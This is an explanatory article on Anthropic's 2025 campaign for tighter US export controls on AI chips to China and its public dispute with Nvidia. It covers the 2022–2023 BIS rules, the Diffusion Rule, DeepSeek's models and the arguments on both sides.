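# Anthropic's campaign for tighter chip export controls and its 2025 dispute with Nvidia

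## Chips, export controls and the two companies before 2025

In 2025 two American companies, Anthropic and Nvidia, fell out in public over how tightly the United States should restrict the sale of AI chips to China. Anthropic develops AI models, including the chatbot Claude. Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train and run such models. From January, Anthropic argued that the government should let fewer advanced chips reach China and do more to stop smuggling. On 1 May Nvidia accused it of telling "tall tales". The United States restricts chip sales through export controls, which forbid companies to send listed goods to listed countries or buyers, or require a government licence to do so. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules.

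### The two companies

Nvidia began in the 1990s with graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that draw the images in computer games by doing many simple calculations at once. AI models need the same kind of arithmetic, and Nvidia came to dominate the market for AI chips as well. *Nvidia lashes out at Biden's last-minute export controls on AI chips* (Goldman, 2025) put the company's share of the GPU market at over 80 per cent. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia earned more abroad than in the United States and got 17 per cent of its revenue from China.

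A group of researchers and managers left OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and founded Anthropic in 2021. Its stated mission is to help the world get safely through the arrival of transformative AI, which it pursues by building advanced models and selling access to them. This work requires very large numbers of chips, some of them from Nvidia, so Anthropic is also a customer of the company it disputes with over export controls.

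### Why compute matters

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. Developers measure it in operations, which are single additions or multiplications. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates that training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for every token (a fragment of a word) in the training text. Two of the six are used to predict the next token and four to work out how to adjust the parameter. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Running the finished model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a developer with many users also needs a great deal of compute after training.

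Kaplan and colleagues also found a regularity that made larger training runs look like a sound investment. They trained language models of many sizes and measured the loss, a score for how badly a model predicts text. When they increased model size and data in step with compute, the loss followed a simple curve:

$$L = (C_c / C)^{0.05}$$

Here C is the compute and C_c is a constant that the researchers fitted to their results. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11 per cent from any starting point. This improvement is modest, but it was useful because it was predictable. The trend held over a range of more than a millionfold, so a company could estimate how much a bigger run would lower the loss. The curve describes errors in predicting text, not how useful a model is, and the researchers expected it to flatten eventually. Four of them, Dario Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish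 and Tom Brown, were working at OpenAI at the time and later helped to found Anthropic, where Amodei is chief executive.

The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The same report estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of two to six each year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives some reason to doubt that a country short of chips could make up the difference with better algorithms. It estimates that 88 per cent of the gains in efficiency between 2017 and 2023 came from the move to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and from a better balance between model size and training data. Both changes help mostly at large scale. If so, a developer with few chips also gains less from new ideas, though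 the estimate rests on extrapolation from smaller experiments.

Compute is also the ingredient a government can most easily stop at a border. Researchers publish algorithms, and much training data is on the open web, but advanced chips are physical goods that very few companies can design or make.

### The controls of 2022 and 2023

In October 2022 BIS restricted exports to China of chips that had both a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and a speed of at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) for exchanging data with other chips. TPP is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The controls also cover foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, including Nvidia's, which are made in Taiwan. BIS gave a military reason for the controls, explaining in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions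 on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) that advanced AI could improve the speed and accuracy of military planning and decisions and could be used for electronic warfare and surveillance.

The H100, then Nvidia's best AI chip, was over both limits. The rule covered only chips that reached both, so Nvidia needed to lower only one. For China, it made the H800, an H100 with the same speed at AI arithmetic but a slower connection to other chips. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that trained its V3 model on H800s, stated in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) that the connection ran at 400 GB/s instead of 900.

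The slower connection was a handicap because thousands of chips share the work of a large training run and constantly pass one another intermediate results, and a chip waiting for data does no useful work. DeepSeek's engineers worked around this during training by avoiding the technique that splits each layer of the model across several chips, which needs the most traffic, and by scheduling the work so that chips calculated while data was in transit. They also fitted each group of chips with eight fast network cards. According to a guide to the rules by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, BIS concluded that chips like the H800 offered "nearly comparable" capability for training. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wrote in *The H20 Problem* that Chinese firms could buy H800s for nearly seven months before the government stopped the sales.

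It did so with a revision in October 2023, which dropped the test of connection speed. From then on a data-centre chip needed a licence for China, which BIS would usually refuse, if it met either of two conditions:

- a TPP of 4,800 or more
- a TPP of 1,600 or more together with a performance density of 5.92 or more

Performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, is a rough measure of how modern a chip is. BIS worried that buyers would combine many smaller chips, each under the old limit, and the second condition covered the modern ones without also restricting obsolete ones. The commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned Nvidia against another redesign. *Where the Chips Fall*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, quotes her as saying that if a new chip enabled China to do AI, "I'm going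 to control it the very next day".

Nvidia announced another redesign, the H20, that November. The revised rule also had a lower band, in which sellers had to notify BIS before exporting to China. For a chip like the H20, that band began at a TPP of 2,400 or a density of 3.2. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9, according to Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst*. Both figures are just under the thresholds, almost certainly by design.

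| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Connection speed | Export to China at the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | about 15,830 | about 19 | 900 GB/s | Restricted since October 2022 |
| H800 | about 15,830 | about 19 | 400 GB/s | Restricted since the October 2023 revision |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | No longer a criterion | No licence needed |

By this measure the H20 has 15 per cent of the H100's processing power, but it is a better chip than that suggests. A model has to read its parameters from memory to produce each token, so memory speed often limits how fast it can answer. The H20 has 96 gigabytes of fast memory that delivers 4 terabytes per second, and the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes it as a chip optimised for running models. The 2023 limits covered processing power but not memory, so China could still get a chip that was weak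 for training models but good for running them.

The H200 and Blackwell chips also come up repeatedly in the dispute. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. All the chips above belong to the Hopper generation, and Blackwell is the generation after it. A Blackwell B200 has roughly 2.3 times the TPP of an H100. The H200 and B200 were both far over the 2023 limits.

In the revision, BIS also tried to close indirect routes by extending the licence requirement to 43 more countries and to Chinese companies' subsidiaries anywhere in the world. CSET pointed out that a Chinese company could still legally rent access to restricted chips through a cloud provider outside the embargoed countries. A buyer in a country without controls could also still order chips and secretly send them on to China.

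### The Diffusion Rule

In its last days, President Biden's administration addressed those indirect routes with the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or Diffusion Rule, released on 13 January 2025. The rule required a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world and set out exemptions. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) describes the aim as keeping the largest computing clusters and the most powerful models in the United States and a few allied countries while allowing most ordinary trade to continue.

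The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Tier 1 held the United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, whose companies could buy chips almost freely. Tier 3 held Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran, and BIS would refuse licences for them by default. Tier 2 held all other countries, including Poland, Israel, India, Switzerland, Singapore and Yemen.

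Each Tier 2 country could import chips with a combined TPP of 790 million between 2025 and 2027. In *The AI Diffusion Framework*, CSIS converted this to 49,901 H100s, worth about $1.25 billion. A government that signed an agreement with Washington on export controls and security could double its allowance. Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s per buyer each year, needed no licence and did not count. The cap also left room for companies that met strict security standards:

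- A trusted company from a Tier 1 country could place up to 7 per cent of its AI computing power in any one Tier 2 country, and up to 25 per cent in Tier 2 as a whole. American companies had to keep at least half of theirs at home.
- An approved company from a Tier 2 country could build up to about 320,000 H100s' worth of capacity by the end of 2027.

The cap was in units of performance, so it allowed fewer chips with each new generation. CSIS calculated that the same cap allowed about 22,000 B200s, or 13,000 of the newer GB300s.

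The rule also covered model weights, the parameters of a trained model, because anyone who copies them can use the model without paying to train it. BIS would require a licence to export the weights of a closed model, one whose developer keeps the weights private, if training had taken more than 10²⁶ operations. By default, it would refuse licences for recipients headquartered outside Tier 1. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, were exempt, as were closed models trained with less compute than would be needed to match the best open one. The law firm Perkins Coie, in *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), put the threshold at roughly double the training compute of the most advanced models at the time, so at first it would have applied to none of them.

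An H100 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If a Tier 2 country put its whole basic allowance into a single cluster, that cluster could reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in a little over three weeks at full speed, or in about two months at a more realistic 40 per cent. The cap alone would therefore not have kept such a country from training frontier models. The rule also barred companies with trusted status from training a model above the threshold outside Tier 1 without permission from BIS, according to the copy of the regulation in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025).

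Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but they never had to because the Trump administration dropped it that month.

### Nvidia's response

Nvidia attacked the rule on the day of its release, which was a change from its earlier approach. According to Goldman, the company had spent only $90,000 on lobbying in Washington in 2022 and $500,000 in 2023, and it usually left policy arguments to trade associations. As late as December 2024, when asked about new controls on chipmaking equipment, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that relations with the administration were great.

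In a company statement, Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president of government affairs, called the rule "misguided" and a "200+ page regulatory morass". He complained that officials had drafted it in secret, and argued that it would weaken American competitiveness without improving security, since it controlled technology already in gaming PCs. He praised the first Trump administration's approach and looked forward to a return to it. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Is Furious Over Biden Admin's Sweeping Tech Export Restrictions* includes another statement, apparently from shortly before the rule's release, in which Finkle warned that country caps would push the world "to alternative technologies".

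Nvidia's point about gaming PCs is weak, because an exception in the rule let sellers ship gaming chips without a licence to almost any buyer outside the embargoed countries. Its claim that the caps would hit ordinary data centres is stronger, because the limits applied to powerful data-centre chips regardless of their intended use.

The warning about alternatives deserves more weight, even though it came from a company that stood to lose sales, because CSIS had a similar worry and no sales at stake. CSIS worried that, over time, Tier 2 countries would come to resent their dependence on Washington, build a modest AI industry of their own and turn to open-weight models, many of them Chinese. It did not expect the Chinese company Huawei to replace Nvidia soon, since Huawei was one to two generations behind in performance and manufacturing.

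## Amodei's case for tighter controls after DeepSeek, January to March 2025

On 6 January 2025, a week before the Diffusion Rule came out, the *Wall Street Journal* published *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* by Dario Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration. Amodei and Pottinger (2025) urged the incoming president to keep the chip controls and close the gaps in them. They predicted that by 2027 AI would probably be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields of science and engineering, and able to finish computer work that takes people months or years. They argued that whoever advanced most in the next four years would be much stronger for decades afterwards, because gains in AI build on one another.

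Their main complaint was that Chinese firms were using shell companies to set up data centres in countries that could still import advanced American chips. They wanted Washington to let such countries have the chips only if the countries promised not to help China's AI industry and their data centres met verifiable security standards. They also wanted it to track exported hardware and to keep the largest data centres in the United States and its closest allies. The Diffusion Rule contained much of what they proposed.

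They also answered an objection that Nvidia would soon raise, that other countries would switch to different suppliers. They argued that Huawei's Ascend chips were much weaker than Nvidia's best and that no notable cluster of them existed outside China, which suggested that Huawei was struggling to meet demand at home. They quoted the chief executive of ASML, the largest maker of chipmaking machines, who had said that restrictions on those machines would leave China 10 to 15 years behind the West.

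The article's date matters because Anthropic's best-known defence of the controls, published three weeks later in reply to a Chinese competitor's success, could look like a reaction to that success. *Why we (don't) need export control* (2025), a critical reply to Amodei on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, quotes an October 2024 essay in which he had already proposed that a coalition of democracies block or delay its adversaries' access to chips.

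### What DeepSeek released

DeepSeek published its V3 model in late December 2024. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which most of the network consists of many small parts, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. It therefore needs about one-eighteenth of the arithmetic of a model of the same size that uses all its parameters. Training on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, assuming six operations per token for each parameter in use.

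DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million hours of chip time, nearly all of it in a run of less than two months on 2,048 H800s. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that comes to $5.576 million, which the press rounded to $6 million. The figure covers only the final training of one model. DeepSeek said explicitly that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries and the cost of serving users.

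This limited figure holds up, though many people doubted it. Epoch AI, an AI research group, calculated from the size of the model and its training data that DeepSeek's chips had done useful arithmetic at only about 23 per cent of their maximum speed. If DeepSeek had hidden much of the chip time, the calculation would have given an implausibly high rate. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates from general formulas that such a model should need about 2.5 million chip hours, close to the reported number. DeepSeek still used much less chip time than some American developers. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) rates as no better than V3, took 30.84 million hours on the superior H100.

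The public reacted with shock only after DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January, the day of President Trump's inauguration. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI had introduced this kind of model with o1-preview the previous September. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further with reinforcement learning. In this process, the model wrote many answers to each question, a program scored them (by checking the final result of a maths problem, for instance), and the training made the better-than-average answers more likely.

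DeepSeek first tried this without any worked examples of reasoning. The resulting prototype, R1-Zero, raised its score on a mathematics competition from 15.6 to 71 per cent, according to a passage from DeepSeek's paper quoted by the technology newsletter Stratechery. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so for R1 the company added thousands of readable examples and further rounds of training. DeepSeek later put the cost of turning V3 into R1 at only $294,000, Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported in September 2025.

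R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on published tests, and DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million output tokens, compared with OpenAI's $60. Epoch AI thought OpenAI's larger profit margin explained most of that gap. By 27 January, DeepSeek's iPhone app had overtaken ChatGPT, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Nvidia's shares fell about 17 per cent in a day, a loss of some $600 billion that TechSpot called a record. Investors feared that if developers could make good models with few chips, they would buy fewer from Nvidia.

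In Washington, the episode raised a different doubt, about whether the export controls worked. They were supposed to hold China back by denying it chips, but a Chinese company had nearly matched the best American models with weaker chips and, it seemed, very little money. CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* described R1 as arriving "contrary to what export controls promised". *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, went further and argued that the controls may be speeding China up, because engineers short of computing power have to learn to use it well.

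### Efficiency and the demand for chips

Amodei replied on 29 January. Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, argued that DeepSeek's success made the controls more important than before. His case has four premises:

- Developers spend efficiency gains on stronger models, so they go on buying more chips.
- AI that is smarter than almost all people at almost everything will take millions of chips, most likely in 2026 or 2027.
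- Only well-enforced export controls can keep China from getting that many.
- It is better for the United States and its allies to have such AI alone than for China to have it too.

Amodei used invented but realistic numbers to explain why efficiency does not reduce demand. Suppose a model that costs $1 million to train can solve 20 per cent of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 per cent and a $100 million model 60 per cent. If a discovery halves the cost of training, a developer can reach 40 per cent for $5 million, or spend the planned $10 million and reach about 46 per cent. Amodei claimed that developers always choose the better model, and usually raise their budgets too, because a more capable model is worth so much more. He therefore found the fall in Nvidia's shares "baffling".

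The record up to then supported Amodei's argument, since spending on the largest training runs had risen steeply for years even as algorithms improved. Lennart Heim and Sihao Huang, two researchers who wrote about DeepSeek for the newsletter ChinaTalk, distinguished two effects of any efficiency gain. It lets a small developer reach a level that only large ones could reach before, and it lets a large developer go further than anyone has. The public noticed the first effect in DeepSeek's work. American companies with far more chips could achieve the second, and they could copy the methods DeepSeek had published.

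Brookings disputed the idea that abundant chips are an advantage, arguing that a company that can always add more has little reason to economise, whereas DeepSeek had no choice. Amodei answered that the controls were not the main cause of DeepSeek's innovations, which he attributed to very talented engineers. The technical evidence partly contradicts him. Stratechery pointed out that DeepSeek had set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 to manage traffic between chips, and had written low-level code to do it because Nvidia's ordinary programming tools did not allow it. There would be little reason to do this on an H100, which has faster connections.

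Other parts of V3's design save money on any chip, including its mixture-of-experts structure and a method of compressing what the model stores about the text it has processed so far. Scarcity probably did make DeepSeek more inventive. But Brookings' conclusion doesn't follow, because the inventions didn't stay in China and were also useful to companies with more chips.

### Was V3 unusually cheap?

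Amodei also denied that V3 was a break with the past. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model he compared with V3, nine to twelve months earlier, so by January 2025 an equally good model should have cost three to four times less. He also judged V3 to be worse than Sonnet, by about as much as halving the training budget would make it. After a full year, the ordinary trend would then produce a saving of

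$$4 \times 2 = 8$$

A model somewhat worse than Sonnet and eight times cheaper to train would therefore be normal. Amodei revealed only that Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train. If it cost $45 million, V3, at $5.6 million, was about eight times cheaper. If it cost $30 million, V3 was only about five times cheaper, which is less than the trend predicts. Amodei concluded that DeepSeek was "on-trend at best".

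Both factors are uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six times for the yearly gain, which would make the ordinary saving 4 to 12 times. The allowance for V3's lower quality depends largely on Amodei's own claim. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, complained in a reply that Amodei had compared DeepSeek's published figures with Anthropic's unpublished tests and a vague cost. Without the allowance for quality, the ordinary saving would be three to four times, and V3 would be somewhat ahead of the trend.

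Still, Amodei was roughly right. DeepSeek's own tests put V3 slightly below Sonnet on software engineering. Epoch AI, which did not sell models, placed DeepSeek about six months behind the leading American developers, compared with Amodei's estimate of seven to ten. Even if DeepSeek was modestly ahead of the trend, its lead would be much smaller than the popular comparison implied, since that comparison set the $6 million cost of one training run against the billions that American companies spend in total.

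For a fairer comparison, Amodei looked at DeepSeek's whole stock of chips. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, had reported that the company had about 50,000 Hopper chips. Amodei put their cost at around $1 billion and guessed that the major American AI companies had two to three times as many. V3's training run used 4 per cent of the reported total, which would have left the rest for experiments, other models and answering users.

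Amodei wrote that he could not be sure of the number, and Brookings called reports of undisclosed computing power unsubstantiated. Amodei also corrected his earlier statement that all 50,000 chips were H100s. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek might not be as disruptive as claimed* cites a higher SemiAnalysis estimate of DeepSeek's hardware spending, $1.6 billion. On either figure, DeepSeek was well equipped by 2024 standards.

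### Millions of chips by 2026 or 2027

Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything to need far more than that: millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. On this view, DeepSeek had shown that a Chinese company could compete while competing was still cheap. Amodei thought R1 had come at an especially favourable moment, because reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that raising the budget from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains, and several companies could afford that. He predicted that this would soon end, as the leading companies raised their spending on reinforcement learning to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars.

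He gave little argument for the figure of millions except that past growth would continue, and his critics had reason to press him on it. Brookings described the need for massive computing power as an assumption of the American AI industry that DeepSeek had put in doubt. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* argues that better algorithms would keep improving models even if the supply of computing power stopped growing, and that controls cannot completely prevent a targeted country from building models near the frontier. In July 2026 another Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3, approached the performance of American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

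Heim and Huang gave a reason for controls that does not depend on the size of training runs. They wrote that AI companies typically use 60 to 80 per cent of their computing power to run models. A country with few chips might train an excellent model but be unable to offer it to many users or run many copies at once. This fits Amodei's description of powerful AI as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", which involves a great many copies working at once. It also suggests that controls would do more to limit uses that need a lot of computing power, such as mass surveillance, than tasks that need only one copy of a model.

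The date powerful AI arrives matters as much as the number of chips. If the head of ASML was right, the controls could hold China back for 10 to 15 years, until its own factories caught up. That would be long enough to decide the contest if powerful AI arrived in 2027 and brought a lasting advantage, but of little use if it arrived in 2040. After President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow sales of the H200 to China, a Brookings commentary centred on this point. It argued that without a clear path to superintelligence, strict controls might achieve little while shutting American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market.

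### Smuggling, renting and Chinese-made chips

Amodei called well-enforced controls "the only thing" that could keep China from getting millions of chips. He repeated the argument he had made with Pottinger that Chinese chips would not soon be competitive, so China would need American ones. He did not think it could smuggle enough. Traders could hide $1 billion of business, he wrote, but would find it hard to hide $10 billion, let alone $100 billion. At $20,000 a chip, those sums would buy 50,000, 500,000 and 5 million chips. DeepSeek's reported stock was about as large as the amount he thought smugglers could hide. He doubted that anyone had designed the controls to stop a few tens of thousands of chips.

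He did not show how he calculated this upper limit, which depends on how hard officials look for smuggling. In June 2026 David Feith (2026), a former Trump administration official, told the Senate banking committee that recent news of smuggling and loopholes suggested "vast quantities" of the most advanced American AI technology had reached China.

Amodei also took DeepSeek's stock of chips as evidence that the controls were working. According to SemiAnalysis, DeepSeek had a mixture of H100s, H800s and H20s. It must have obtained any H100s through smuggling, had probably bought the H800s before the controls were revised in October 2023, and could still buy H20s legally. Amodei reasoned that if China could evade the controls at will, DeepSeek would have had only H100s. That is a fair inference about a period when Chinese companies could buy decent chips legally and had less need to smuggle,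 but it is little evidence of how many chips smugglers could supply once the legal options ran out.

Amodei's denial that DeepSeek proved the controls a failure was better supported, because they had hardly begun to work. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reported Nvidia's confirmation that it had delivered the H800s used for R1 before the restrictions on them took effect. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), which also appeared in The Wire China, blamed the Commerce Department, which realised within a month that the 2022 rules had left a gap for the H800 but took nearly a year to close it. The commentary argued that DeepSeek would have found its model harder to train with only H20s. Heim and Huang added that controls take effect slowly, since Chinese companies could go on using the data centres they had already built, and that the real test would come when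 those companies needed to upgrade or expand.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave the best evidence that the controls hurt the company. He had said its problem was never funding but "the embargo on high-end chips", and that it needed four times the computing power to get comparable results. Amodei and Pottinger had cited a very similar remark, by a Chinese chief executive they did not name, to show that the controls were effective. Yet three weeks later Amodei wrote that DeepSeek was "not substantially more resource-constrained" than American AI companies. The two claims are compatible only if DeepSeek had enough chips for V3 and R1 but the embargo hindered what it wanted to do next. That is plausible, but it means the two models are weak evidence of how well the controls would work in the long run.

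Brookings named two other ways China could get computing power even if smuggling were limited. It would eventually make its own advanced chips, and in the meantime its companies could use chips in other countries. Renting chips abroad was the more urgent problem for Amodei's argument because it was legal and companies did not need to hide it. Heim and Huang wrote that DeepSeek had unlimited access to foreign cloud providers. Amodei did not discuss renting in the essay, although he and Pottinger had proposed conditions on foreign data centres that would have covered part of it.

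A company or government could also steal a model instead of training one. In its March submission to the White House, Anthropic (2025) warned that the theft of even one frontier model could seriously damage the whole export control system. The thief would still need chips to run the model at scale, so theft would weaken the controls without making them pointless.

### One side with powerful AI, or two

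Amodei's last premise was that China's access to chips would affect the balance of power. If China obtained millions of them, he expected a "bipolar" world in which both it and the United States had powerful AI. He doubted that this balance would last, because China could direct more talent, money and attention to military uses and, with its large industrial base, might take a commanding lead "not just for AI but for everything". If China could not get the chips, he expected the world to be "unipolar", at least for a time. Since AI can help build better AI, the United States and its allies might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one.

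Amodei presented a lasting American lead only as a possibility. He wrote that the aim was to deny authoritarian countries military dominance, and that everyone should share in the benefits of AI for science and medicine. He said he did not see DeepSeek's researchers as adversaries, but was concerned that they answered to an authoritarian government. He did not ask what the United States might do with such a lead, or who would restrain it.

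Several critics started from that omission. *Why we (don't) need export control* calls the two worlds a false choice. It argues that openly published models could support a third, in which many countries develop AI and check one another's work. It also questions whether the United States deserves this much trust, given that its AI companies adapt to whichever government is in office and Anthropic had made its models available for American defence work. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China’s Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* summed up Amodei's position as a preference for all-powerful American-owned AI over all-powerful Chinese-owned AI.

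Wolf thought that open weights made the idea of an arms race unconvincing. Anyone could download R1, run it without sending data to China and build on it, and people had already made several hundred versions. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, noticed that Amodei never mentioned that DeepSeek's weights were open. This was a serious gap in the essay, because a country can hardly keep a monopoly on powerful AI while a rival gives away something almost as good.

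But DeepSeek, or the Chinese government, could stop releasing models openly once one had real military value. Anyone who downloaded a model would also still need the chips to run millions of copies. Wolf's objection is a good argument against treating R1 as a Chinese weapon, but a weaker one against Amodei's worry about much more powerful systems.

Chinese engineers raised a more basic doubt, according to Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible*. One wrote in a widely shared rebuttal that export controls might delay some breakthroughs but could not decide the outcome, because AI was spreading as computing and energy had before it. Another remarked that blowing out someone else's candle does not make yours brighter. That is hard to dispute as a comment on science, but Amodei's argument was about military strength, which is relative. If he was right that even a few years'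 lead could become permanent, his case required only that the controls delay China.

Brookings accepted the goal of American leadership but questioned the means. It recommended domestic investment and light regulation to speed up American progress, rather than controls to slow competitors. Amodei agreed that American companies had to build better models in any case. Under his argument, a country can both invest at home and restrict exports, unless the controls make its competitors faster, and the evidence from DeepSeek for that is thin.

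### The March requests

On 6 March, in response to a White House call for proposals for an AI action plan, Anthropic asked the government to control exports of the H20, as Amodei had already done in his essay. Anthropic conceded that the chip was worse than the H100 for initial training, but pointed out that it excelled at generating text, which reinforcement learning requires in enormous quantities. By Epoch AI's estimates, R1 generated about 2 trillion tokens of trial answers in the main phase of its reinforcement learning alone. The government soon restricted H20 exports, and in a further submission in April Anthropic welcomed the "recent H20 ban".

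The company also wanted any country with a high risk of smuggling to sign an agreement with Washington before it could host data centres with more than 50,000 American chips. The country would have to align its export controls with American ones, act against smuggling to China and stop its companies from working with the Chinese military. Anthropic also asked for more money for BIS and for a lower limit on the orders that Tier 2 countries could place without a licence. The Diffusion Rule set that limit at 1,700 H100s, and Anthropic did not propose a new figure. An order of that size was worth about $40 million, so 25 buyers acting for a smuggler could have collected the $1 billion worth of chips that Amodei thought it possible to hide. These requests set Anthropic apart from much of the industry. *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* (Jones, 2025) noted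 that Microsoft had published its case against the Diffusion Rule only a week earlier.

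## Anthropic's comment on the Diffusion Rule and Nvidia's reply, April and May 2025

When BIS released the Diffusion Rule in January, it invited public comments until 15 May, the day companies would have to start complying. By late April the Trump administration was considering large changes to the rule. Anthropic filed its comment on 29 April and published a summary on its blog the next day. On 1 May Nvidia accused Anthropic of telling "tall tales", referring to one sentence about fake pregnancies and live lobsters. The comment is mostly about other things, and Nvidia did not reply to most of them.

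### Why Anthropic wanted to keep the rule

In its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), Anthropic asked the Trump administration to keep and strengthen a rule it had inherited from the Biden administration. Anthropic repeatedly credited the first Trump administration with laying the foundations of the controls. Nvidia had praised that administration in January for the opposite policy.

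Anthropic repeated Amodei's forecast that AI as capable as Nobel Prize winners, which it called powerful AI, could arrive as early as late 2026 or 2027. Such systems would also operate laboratory equipment and robots through digital connections. Anthropic predicted that the first country to build them "will gain a decisive strategic advantage". Amodei's January essay had presented a lasting lead only as a possibility. The comment does not argue for the stronger claim, even though a decisive advantage would justify controls that a modest one would not.

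Anthropic named two dangers, cyberattacks and biological weapons in the hands of adversaries. It did not mention the possibility of powerful AI escaping its developers' control.

Anthropic then argued that China had the people, money and industry for powerful AI, and that chips were the bottleneck. It cited DeepSeek's founder, who had complained that Chinese companies needed up to four times the computing power of American ones. Anthropic expected this disadvantage to grow, because American chips would improve while the export limits stayed the same. It wrote that by 2027, training could cost ten times more for countries using only the older chips that the rules allowed.

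A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Anthropic assumed that chip performance doubles every two years. The export limit, a TPP of 4,800, is just below that of the A100, Nvidia's best AI chip of 2020. Seven years of such growth, from 2020 to 2027, multiplies performance by

$$2^{7/2} \approx 11$$

But the limit applies only to the chips China imports. Anthropic's own figures for Huawei's Ascend 910C imply a TPP of about 12,500, more than two and a half times the limit. Chinese developers would be stuck at the 2020 level only if Huawei could not make enough of these chips or the chips were poor in some other way.

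To show that Huawei was falling behind, Anthropic compared four chips by how much computation they do for each watt of electricity:

| Chip | Year | Trillion operations per second | Power in watts | Trillion operations per second per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910 | 2019 | 320 | 350 | 0.91 |
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | 312 | 400 | 0.78 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2024 | 780 | 750 | 1.04 |
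| Nvidia GB200 | 2024 | 2,500 | 1,200 | 2.08 |

On these figures, Huawei's older chip was slightly more efficient than Nvidia's, but its newer one was only half as efficient. Nvidia had improved by 167 per cent between the two generations and Huawei by 14 per cent. This is good evidence that Nvidia was improving faster, but weak evidence of what China could build. A developer using the 910C would need about three times as many chips and twice as much electricity for the same work, which would be more expensive but still possible. Anthropic conceded that Huawei's complete systems, which join hundreds of chips, could nominally match or exceed Nvidia's.

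Anthropic's evidence about quantity was more relevant. Citing CSIS, it wrote that only 20 per cent of Huawei's 910B chips were made without defects, and that this share had not improved. Export restrictions also kept Chinese factories from buying the most advanced chipmaking machines. DeepSeek had reportedly concluded that Chinese chips and software were years away from being a real alternative to American ones.

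Anthropic also tried to show that the controls were already working. It cited an Epoch AI estimate that, since late 2021, the compute used to train American models had grown fivefold a year, compared with only threefold for Chinese models. But BIS first restricted AI chips in October 2022, about a year after the Chinese slowdown began, so those restrictions can't have started it.

### Data centres abroad and stockpiles of chips

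Anthropic's other large worry was that American companies would build their data centres abroad. It compared data centres to solar panels and lithium-ion batteries, which American companies developed first, but Chinese firms now control more than 90 per cent of the solar industry and 80 per cent of battery production capacity. Some foreign governments were offering hundreds of billions of dollars in investment and energy to attract AI data centres. Anthropic warned that without controls, the United States might within three to five years depend on foreign data centres to run its models and perhaps to train them.

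The comparison is loose because Chinese companies took over the solar industry, whereas the foreign data centres would contain American chips, and many would belong to American companies. Oracle, for example, planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, the country that CSIS expected the rule to hurt most. Malaysia had been on course to have the world's third-largest data-centre capacity by 2026.

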